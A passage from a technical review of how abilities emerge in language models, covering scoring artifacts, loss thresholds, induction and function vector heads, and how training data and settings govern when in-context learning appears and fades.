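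The conversion also goes wrong when some tokens are much harder than others. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They trained small models on sequences of numbers that switch between several hidden rules, with a label marking each switch. When an earlier sequence resumes, the model has to use the label to recall which rule applies. The models didn't learn to predict the first item after the label until well into training, much later than they learned to predict the items after it. The researchers scored predictions by mean squared error, so strict scoring can't have caused the delay. They saw a similar gap between the first and second tokens of the answer when they tested training snapshots of the language model OLMo on a translation task given in the prompt.

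Suppose a model gets the first token of a ten-token translation right 5 percent of the time and each later token right 95 percent of the time. Its average per-token accuracy is 86 percent, so we would estimate from the average that 0.86^10, or 22 percent, of its translations will be fully correct. The actual share is 0.05 × 0.95^9, or about 3 percent. Few-shot tasks may often have this structure, because the model has to work out the task from the examples before it can get the first token of the answer right.

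Another objection is that researchers choose the smooth score after seeing the jump. Almost any rising curve looks straight under some transformation, so finding one that removes a jump proves little. Edit distance and the Brier score are at least standard measures that nobody designed to remove jumps. But the computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. A forecaster could meet this objection by choosing the score in advance, predicting a larger model's result and then testing the prediction.

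### Thresholds in the loss

Scoring can't be the whole explanation if jumps or flat stretches remain on a continuous metric. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some discontinuities do remain. Separate training runs can also fall into two clusters on a continuous loss, which is relevant to the explanation from chance.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about benchmarks. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Plotted against pretraining loss, the scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so models with the same loss did about equally well regardless of size.

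Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference. The prompt format probably doesn't explain it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, improved from the start.

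They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score. The probability of the right answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell before the threshold, but no lower than 0.75. A model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 gets exactly that score, since 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The early improvement came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers, not from knowing the subject.

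Strict scoring is a poor explanation of those two results. The evidence on GSM8K is weaker, because Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, and p^L would produce a flat start on word problems with several steps. All four thresholds also come from the same three training runs. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on these benchmarks.

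Scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The curve bends rather than jumps, but forecasters still can't tell from the flat part where the bend will come. Du and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Their figure of 2.2 isn't a general threshold, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer.

Their result suggests a way to find a bend with less compute. If ability depends on loss and not on size, a developer can train a small model for longer until it reaches the loss planned for a large one. The 1.5-billion-parameter run passed the same threshold as the 32-billion-parameter run and used about an eighteenth of the compute, by the usual estimate of 6ND operations. The method can't reach very low losses, because a small model eventually stops improving however much text it is trained on.

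### Opposite trends that cancel out

An average score can also stay flat while scores on some questions rise and others fall. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each question with a version of the Brier score that depends only on the right option's share of the probability.

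As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions got worse and then better, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse, and then improved again. These trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until about the point where the easy questions started their second improvement. Wu and Lo found the same pattern to varying degrees on five BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

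One of the hard questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs gave it an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation will do worse than one that guesses, and a larger model that accounts for it will recover. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. They offer both explanations only as possibilities.

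Part of the pattern may come from the sorting. Wu and Lo define a question as easy if the models below the threshold did well on it. Suppose the smallest models give all four options similar probabilities, and slightly larger ones develop arbitrary preferences. Questions where the preference happens to be right will end up in the easy group and appear to improve, and the rest will appear to get worse, even if no model has learned anything. In one of the easiest questions, about how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, the options are 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent. Small models gave them average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09, which could reflect only a bias towards the first option or the largest number. Sorting the questions with one set of models and measuring the trends with another would help show whether the sorting contributes to the pattern.

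In Wu and Lo's data, the continuous score turned the jump on the Persian questions into a smooth rise, as the scoring view predicts, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past the threshold. They therefore fit separate trends to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and combine the trends to forecast the rise. The smaller models' average score barely moves, so any warning of the rise would have to come from the individual questions.

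## The view that a circuit forms suddenly during training

Strict scoring can't explain why the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in Olsson and colleagues' training runs, because that score is continuous. They attribute the rise to a circuit forming in the model at that point. A circuit is a small group of components that together carry out one operation. If other abilities also depend on circuits that form quickly, those abilities could appear just as suddenly.

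### How an induction head works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer adds information to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key for every earlier token. It then "attends" to the tokens whose keys match best, meaning that it copies information mainly from them. Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each token separately.

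Suppose a model has to continue this text, in which each word is one token:

```
Zadie Okafor phoned, and an hour later Zadie
```

Nothing in its training data tells the model Zadie's surname, so it has to find the name in the prompt. Two attention heads in different layers can do this together:

1. At "Okafor", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token before it. It adds to the vector for "Okafor" the information that the preceding token was "Zadie". It does the same at every other position.
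2. At the second "Zadie", an induction head in a later layer computes a query for tokens that came after "Zadie". The key at "Okafor" matches, so the head attends to "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies "Okafor" forward, which raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more probable.

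A standard one-layer transformer can't have an induction head, because the key at the token the head attends to has to contain information about the token before it. Only an earlier layer can put that information there.

Neither head helps much without the other, because the induction head needs information from the previous-token head to identify which token followed "Zadie" and complete the pattern. Training adjusts each parameter according to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss, so each head improves slowly while the other is useless. Once both work slightly, an improvement in either reduces the loss by more, and learning speeds up.

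### The evidence from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some with attention only, and the six largest had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Every standard model with more than one layer went through what they call a phase change. Within the same short stretch of training, induction heads formed, the model gained over 75 percent of its final in-context learning score, and the loss briefly fell more steeply, the only time its curve stopped flattening out. In the large models, the phase change came about 1 to 2 percent of the way through training.

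Changes in individual predictions also suggest copying. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. Afterwards, the model was much better at completing later occurrences of the name "Dursley". But it was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and a circuit that continues repeated patterns would predict it again.

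None of this proves that induction heads cause the rise in the score. The model may at that point gain a general ability to combine heads from different layers, which would let induction heads and other useful circuits form together. Olsson and colleagues tested the causal claim in two ways.

They first changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

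new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. When s is near 0, a head can match on the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the phase change, one-layer models with this design should also go through it, and they did. Two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction heads are enough to produce the rise in small models, although larger models may also use other mechanisms.

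They also removed, or ablated, attention heads one at a time from the small models at many points in training, more than 50,000 ablations in all, and measured the effect on the score. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the score, apparently because the model then used context to predict some tokens that it would otherwise have predicted without context. They did not run ablations on the large models, where the compute required grows faster than the number of parameters.

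Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, as the table shows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context learning" here means the fall in loss at later tokens, not few-shot accuracy. The evidence for the large models is also weaker because the snapshots of each run were far apart, so two changes are more likely to seem simultaneous.

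Even in two-layer models, the simple description of an induction head is incomplete. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported replacing the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the loss difference from removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches (or to the first token) recovered only about 65 percent. Allowing matches on two tokens in a row added 10 percentage points.

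Olsson and colleagues found that model size made little difference to the in-context learning score, even when they varied the starting position from which they measured the fall in loss to the last token in the context, the 8,192nd. Small models did slightly better by some of these measures. The score therefore reflects little of what makes larger models better at few-shot tasks.

### Gradual parts, sudden whole

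*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how the circuit forms by training two-layer, attention-only transformers on a matching task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. The models soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave about 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

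To find which parts of the circuit make learning sudden, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed some of the circuit's computations at their correct values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. If learning is still sudden, the unclamped computations must include parts that depend on one another. If learning becomes smooth, the unclamped computations probably don't include such parts.

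When the model had to learn the full circuit, the phase change lasted about 200,000 training steps. When the previous-token head's work was done for it, the change was still sudden but lasted about 75,000 steps. When the model only had to learn to copy the label to the output, it learned smoothly. The researchers concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

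A toy model shows why smooth parts can produce a sudden whole. Singh and colleagues used three vectors whose product had to equal a target, but single numbers are enough to show the effect. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the circuit works only as well as their product:

loss = ½ × (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a at a rate of (1 − abc) × bc. If b and c are both 0.01, that rate is only about 0.0001. If b and c are both 1 and a is still small, it is close to 1. The next table shows how all three parts change when they start at 0.01 and are trained together, with time in arbitrary units.

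| Time | Strength of each part | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.000008 | 0.500 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 98 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

The circuit takes 98 units to reach about a tenth of its full strength and 2 more to reach nine tenths. If b and c are fixed at 1, a passes a tenth after 0.1 units and nine tenths after 2.3. The final rise takes about as long in both cases, but the interaction adds a long wait before it. On a graph of the whole run, a rise that takes 2 units out of 100 looks like a jump.

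The loss in this example is continuous throughout, so the jump doesn't come from a strict score, and rescoring wouldn't remove it. Measuring the parts would give some warning, because by time 90 each is ten times as strong as it was at the start, while the loss has barely changed.

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) gives a related explanation based on nested nonlinearities. An attention head converts its matching scores into weights with a nonlinear function, one whose output isn't proportional to its input. In an induction head, the later head's scores depend on the earlier head's weights, so one nonlinear function is nested inside another. While the inner function has little effect on the output, it gets only a weak training signal, and the model has to learn the steps in sequence. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context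 Learning* (2025), Reddy reduced the induction head to a model with three parameters, which set the attention scores directly.

Both explanations attribute the jump to a chain of steps that work only together, but they divide the chain differently. Singh and colleagues point out that Reddy's measurements inside the network during training show which changes occur together, but not which ones cause the jump. Clamping tests causes more directly, but all of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, for which researchers can specify the correct computation in advance.

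### Simple solutions that come first

A training run can also stall because the model has learned an easier solution that partly works. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Every training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

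Suppose a sequence of two symbols so far is A B A B A A B A. One way to predict the next symbol is to count how often each has appeared. A has appeared five times and B three times, so A seems more likely. A better way is to count only the symbols that followed earlier As, because the last symbol is A. B followed A three times and A followed A once. Edelman and colleagues' formula for the best estimate adds 1 to each count, so the probability of B is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 67 percent. This approach needs what they call a statistical induction head, which uses every earlier occurrence of the current symbol.

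The models went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They soon learned to count symbols, and their loss then fell only slightly for a long time. Finally, the loss dropped quickly to nearly the lowest possible value as the statistical induction head formed. One-layer models never made this last improvement. When Edelman and colleagues made each symbol depend on the two before it, the models went through four stages, using a more complex method at each one.

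The simple solution seems to delay the better one. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains for which counting symbols gave no useful information. These models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In a simplified model, the researchers traced the delay to the order in which the layers learn. Early in training, the signal for the first layer favours attending to the current token, which leads to counting symbols. It favours attending to the previous token, as an induction head requires, only after the second layer has started to take the right form.

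A flat stretch in a training curve may therefore mean only that the model has reached the limit of its current method, not the limit of what it can learn. Edelman and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to natural language.

### Function vector heads

Literal copying can't explain most few-shot prompting. Consider this prompt:

```
France => Paris
Japan => Tokyo
Kenya =>
```

The answer, "Nairobi", doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name the capital and then recall Kenya's capital from pretraining.

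Olsson and colleagues suggest that some induction heads copy more loosely, matching tokens that are similar rather than identical and copying something related to what followed. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that helped translate between English, French and German. Another matched lines such as "April frog" and "March snake" because both contained a month and an animal, and gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. Both heads also met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens. These few examples show that induction heads can do more than copy text, but not how much of few-shot learning depends on them.

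In Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, a different kind of head, the function vector head, mattered most for few-shot accuracy. These heads produce function vectors, which are patterns of activity inside the model that each represent a task, such as naming capitals. Adding a function vector to the model's computation can make the model do the task without useful examples.

To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that France might be paired with Tokyo, and replaced a head's output with its average. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function vector score. In most of their 12 models, adding the combined output of the highest-scoring heads restored much of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

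Function vector heads and induction heads overlap little. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 percent for both function vector score and induction score, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. Function vector heads still typically have higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so the two scores are related.

This relationship may have misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, including any that also had high function vector scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the heads that also had high function vector scores, in models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply. In the smallest model, with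 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally, so results from very small models may not apply to larger ones.

Removing a component can understate its importance if other components do the same job. In Singh and colleagues' network, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point because the other induction heads compensated, even though that head could reach 98 percent accuracy on its own. Function vector heads might similarly compensate when induction heads are removed from Yin and Steinhardt's models, which would hide part of the induction heads' role. But this doesn't explain why induction heads failed to compensate when function vector heads were removed.

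Some of Olsson and colleagues' more abstract induction heads might count as function vector heads by Yin and Steinhardt's measure, in which case the papers would partly describe the same heads under different names. The two papers would still disagree about whether pure copying heads drive few-shot accuracy in larger models, and the direct evidence favours Yin and Steinhardt.

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots of each of seven models from Pythia, a public family of language models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in all seven models, and their scores rose sharply and then levelled off. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, but it kept rising gradually throughout training, without the single early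 jump seen in the in-context learning score. Since this accuracy is an average over 19 tasks, it could hide sudden improvements on some of them.

Earlier in training, many strong function vector heads had high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Heads that ended up as strong induction heads never had high function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help the more complex function vector mechanism develop, though some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout. Alternatively, the heads might perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they start to do other things. This second explanation fits less well with the finding that removing function vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage.

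The stepping-stone idea implies that simple solutions help, but in Edelman and colleagues' experiments they caused a delay. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing the idea by removing induction heads during training to see how this affects function vector heads. If function vector heads form just as well without induction heads, the early phase change matters much less for few-shot learning.

### From training time to model size

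These jumps all happen during training, but GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition was between finished models of different sizes. A circuit can explain that kind of jump only if, at the end of training, the larger model has it and the smaller one lacks it or has a much weaker version.

Induction heads don't meet this condition, except in the very smallest models. In Olsson and colleagues' large models, the heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. The researchers saved snapshots of these models at steps that doubled each time, so they might have missed moderate differences in timing. The Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, process about 2 million tokens per step, so they reached step 1,000 after about 2 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens. If GPT-3 followed the same pattern, even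 its smallest model had induction heads within the first 2 percent of training, so their formation can't explain why only the largest model was good at three-digit addition.

The exception is the step from one layer to two. Olsson and colleagues think this may explain why Kaplan and colleagues' one-layer models didn't fit the scaling law for deeper ones. If so, a circuit does cause a jump between finished models, and a researcher who understood the circuit could predict the jump from the architecture alone. But this helps little with forecasting, because every modern language model has many layers.

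Model size might matter for other circuits that form later in training, if they form sooner in larger models and developers stop training before smaller models have them. Experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest why larger models might form circuits sooner. Their network had eight heads in its second layer, and it learned the task sooner with all eight than with any one of them alone. A model with more heads is more likely to have one that starts close to something useful. In the toy model, starting the three parts at 0.1 instead of 0.01 shortens the wait before the rise from 98 units to 8.

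Du and colleagues' MMLU results are compatible with this account, because smaller models generally need more tokens to reach the loss at which scores start to rise. But the scores rose gradually, and Du and colleagues did not identify a circuit responsible for the rise.

A small model might also lack room for a circuit, however long it trains. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function vector scores in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and suggest that it may be too small for function vector heads. Above that size, they found no clear trend with model size. The highest scores were in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, which have unusually wide attention heads for their size, while a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had low scores. A model's shape may therefore matter as well as its parameter count.

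To show that a circuit caused a jump in ability between two model sizes, researchers would have to find the circuit in the larger model, show that the ability depends on it, and show that the smaller model lacks it. They could then train the smaller model for longer to see whether it was too small or its training had stopped too early. None of these papers does this for GPT-3's arithmetic or any other jump that Wei and colleagues listed.

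If researchers already know the circuit, they may be able to forecast when it will form. Singh and colleagues found that each part formed much faster when they clamped the others, so they suggest that short experiments on the parts could show how a change in the data will affect when the whole circuit forms. Such experiments would also help predict the effect of settings such as context length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports that longer contexts delay induction heads. But researchers worked out how induction heads operate by studying models that already had them. For an ability that no model yet has, they would first have to guess which parts to measure.

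## The view that training data and settings decide when it appears

Induction heads copy from earlier text, so a model trained on text without repetition would gain nothing by forming them. This suggests that the training data may determine whether and when in-context learning appears. On this view, in-context learning follows rules as regular as the scaling laws, but these rules depend on variables that the loss law leaves out. These include how often words recur within a passage, how many different tasks the data contains, how long the passages are, and how many passages the model processes before each parameter update. Researchers have tested the effects of varying all of these, mostly in small models.

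### Bursts, rare items and skewed frequencies

Words in real text tend to come in bursts. A surname may be missing from a thousand pages and then occur ten times on one. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether this and other patterns typical of language produce in-context learning.

The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, then a final character whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times among the eight. In the other sequences, all the characters were chosen at random.

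A model can solve a bursty sequence by finding the matching character and copying its label (in-context learning), or by storing every character's label in its parameters during training (in-weights learning). Chan and colleagues tested for each separately. The in-context test used two characters that the model had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so a model that ignored the examples would score 50 percent. In the in-weights test, the model had seen the final character in training, but the character was not among the eight examples. Only a stored label could help, and a guess would be right on average once in 1,600 attempts.

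More bursty sequences or more characters in the training data improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Chan and colleagues increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. In a million sequences, each character would appear in the final position about 10,000 times if there were 100 characters, but only about 78 times if there were 12,800. Memorising is slow when each label appears so rarely, whereas copying works the same way for every character. The models with 1,600 characters memorised more slowly even after the researchers allowed for how often each character had appeared, so rarity isn't the whole reason.

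In-context learning also improved when the drawings of a character varied more. This surprised the researchers because the variation made the task harder, but it hampered memorising more than copying. Giving a character several possible labels, with one used consistently within each sequence, had a similar effect. Words with several meanings behave similarly in real text.

None of these models kept both abilities, but large language models have both. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by making some characters much more common than others. They set each character's frequency in proportion to 1/rank^α, where the most common character has rank 1. With α = 0, all 12,800 characters are equally common, and the model learned only from context. With α = 1, the ten most common characters make up about 29 percent of the data, and the model memorised those ten while still learning new characters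 from context. With higher values of α, it lost in-context learning. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, though the researchers caution that the best value may depend on how they trained the models.

The architecture also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design, on the same data with the same number of parameters, and none beat chance on the in-context test.

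### Enough different tasks

Copying a label is a simple kind of in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a harder kind, in which the model has to work out a new rule from examples. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples, and each example paired eight input numbers with an output, which was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. Each set of eight weights counted as one task. The researchers varied the number of tasks in pretraining and then tested the models on new tasks.

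In a simpler version, each task multiplies its input by a single weight, and pretraining contains only two tasks, doubling and tripling. A prompt then gives the examples 1 → 5 and 2 → 10, followed by an input of 3. A model that has learned only to recognise its pretraining tasks will answer 9, because tripling is the closer of the two. If the model has instead learned to estimate the weight from the examples, it will answer about 15.

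Raventós and colleagues could calculate the best possible predictions under each approach. The best recogniser assumes the task is one of the pretraining tasks and averages those tasks' weights, counting the ones that fit the examples better more heavily. The best general method is ridge regression, a standard way of estimating weights from noisy data. With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer performed like the recogniser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its performance gradually approached that of ridge regression and eventually almost matched it.

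The change was smooth at any fixed amount of training. The threshold appeared when training used more sequences without adding tasks. With up to 16,384 (2^14) tasks, more training made the model more like the recogniser and so worse at new tasks. With 32,768 (2^15) or more, it made the model more like ridge regression and so better at new tasks.

Raventós and colleagues also found that the threshold rises with task difficulty. It roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of weights, from about 2^14 tasks for 8 weights to 2^16 for 32. It was also higher for larger models, at least up to a point. A transformer with half as many layers and half the width crossed it between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. One possible reason is that a larger model can store more tasks, so it needs more variety before it switches to the general method. The higher threshold for larger models goes against the idea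 that scale by itself produces in-context learning.

Above the threshold, the models did well on new tasks but had a slightly higher pretraining loss than the recogniser could achieve. One model could therefore have a higher pretraining loss than another and still be better at in-context learning. For regression, a researcher can count the tasks and calculate which side of the threshold a model is on. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less clear what counts as a task in a large collection of text, let alone how to count them.

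### In-context learning that fades

Below the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' smaller transformers approached ridge regression early in training, then moved back towards the recogniser. The training time before they turned back grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the tasks about doubled it. Chan and colleagues had also seen some models lose in-context learning late in training.

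In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model on the same characters as Chan and colleagues had, but for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long. All the sequences were bursty, so the model could always find the label in the context. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then slowly fell, while in-weights accuracy gradually increased. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer tracking only the loss would have missed the decline in in-context accuracy.

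The in-context test used familiar characters with new labels, so the labels the model had stored during training were always wrong. A falling score therefore shows that the model relied less on the prompt, but it might still have been able to copy labels from the prompt for characters with no stored label.

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the fading of in-context learning. Wider networks, which have more room for information at each position, reached a higher peak and lost the ability more slowly. Singh and colleagues then trained separate models on sequences that only copying could solve and sequences that only memorising could solve. Extra width helped with memorising but not consistently with copying, so they concluded that width probably slows the fading by reducing competition for space inside the network. Penalising large parameters prevented the fading for as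 long as the models were trained, but left them with little or no in-weights learning.

Training can favour memorising even when copying already gives the right label. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happens because an attention head spreads some of its attention over tokens that don't match, so it can never copy a label with complete certainty. Memorising has no such limit, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of the right answer rises, even when accuracy is already 100 percent.

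*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a fuller account, in which the strategy that replaces in-context learning is a form of in-weights learning constrained by the context. "Coopetition" means that the two strategies cooperate as well as compete. In-context learning develops faster, but long training favours the other strategy. The paper's small mathematical model of this process led to a further experiment, in which the final image exactly matched one in the context instead of being another drawing of the same character. The long-run preference for the other strategy then disappeared, and in-context learning persisted. This fits the earlier suggestion about imperfect matches.

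In Singh and colleagues' experiments, more variation between drawings of the same character raised the peak of in-context learning but made the decline steeper. Using more characters raised the peak and made the decline gentler. With the same total of 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each did better on both measures than 1,600 characters with 160 each.

More compute does not necessarily increase in-context learning. The effect depends on whether the developer uses it for a wider model, a deeper one, longer training or more varied data. Developers often train small models on far more text than the scaling laws recommend, because small models are cheaper to run. Singh and colleagues warn that this could gradually remove in-context learning without anyone noticing.

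Singh et al. did not test whether in-context learning fades in large language models. It did fade when they replaced the images with groups of similar tokens from the LLaMA language models, but the task was still matching items to labels. Natural language has a large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies, both of which delayed fading in their experiments. Yin and Steinhardt found that the Pythia models' few-shot accuracy was still rising at the end of training, so those models show no sign of fading either.

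### A formula for when induction heads form

The most exact rule of this kind applies to models trained on ordinary text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences processed before each update) and the context length (the number of tokens in each sequence). They also used six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

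They scored each model's best head with Olsson and colleagues' test on repeated random tokens. This score stays low, rises abruptly and then levels off. They fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the point where the first two met as the moment when induction heads start to form. Over 35 models, the number of training tokens at that point was close to

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the batch size and C is the context length. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Here is the formula worked through for two settings, the second of which is the one used for Pythia.

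| | Small batch | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, B | 16 | 1,024 |
| Context length, C | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| B^0.63 | 5.74 | 78.8 |
| C^0.38 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Tokens before the heads start to form | 46 million | 820 million |
| Tokens per update, B × C | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| Updates before the heads start to form | 2,800 | 390 |

The second model needs about 18 times as many tokens but only a seventh as many updates. Doubling the batch size cuts the updates needed by about 23 percent but raises the tokens needed by about 55 percent, because a larger batch gives a better estimate of how to change the parameters, but the improvement is less than proportional to the batch size. Differences in settings like these may explain why earlier researchers, who measured the timing in tokens, reported figures from 64 million to 3 billion.

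Yin and Steinhardt's date for Pythia is around step 1,000, later than the step 390 given by Aoyama and colleagues' formula. But Yin and Steinhardt had few snapshots, and the formula marks the start of the rise.

The formula omits model size because it made no significant difference (p = 0.966). The fitted exponent for size was −0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. That interval rules out a strong effect but not a moderate one, since at its ends a model 100 times larger would need 45 percent fewer updates or 78 percent more. Aoyama and colleagues say their model sizes span more than three orders of magnitude, but the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters is a factor of 140, or just over two orders of magnitude.

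The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens equals the number of updates times B × C, so the predicted and observed counts both include the known quantity B × C. Predicting the number of updates is a harder test. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, repeating this until they had held out every model once. The formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the number of updates.

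They also trained two more models with different random seeds for each of six settings. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the three-seed averages, which they report as logarithms.

| Batch size | Context length | Updates, formula | Updates, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
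| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula gets the overall trend right, but it is off by more than a third for two of the six settings. Variation between seeds doesn't explain these errors, since its standard deviation was at most about 16 percent. That is small compared with the variation other researchers have found for some abilities, as the next section describes.

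Refitting the version of the formula that predicts the number of updates to these six settings changes its batch-size exponent from −0.37 to −0.47. The three seeds gave similar exponents, so the difference probably comes from using fewer settings. With the new constants, the prediction rises from 46 to 57 million tokens for the small-batch example and falls from 820 to 690 million for Pythia. A developer could use the formula to predict the timing roughly but not exactly.

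The formula may also fail for long contexts. It predicts that the heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer, which seems to contradict the delay that longer contexts cause in artificial tasks. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from, but also makes the right token harder to find. They suspect that the benefits level off while the difficulty keeps growing. In one set of their runs, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads did seem to form later at the longest lengths.

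### How much repetition the heads need

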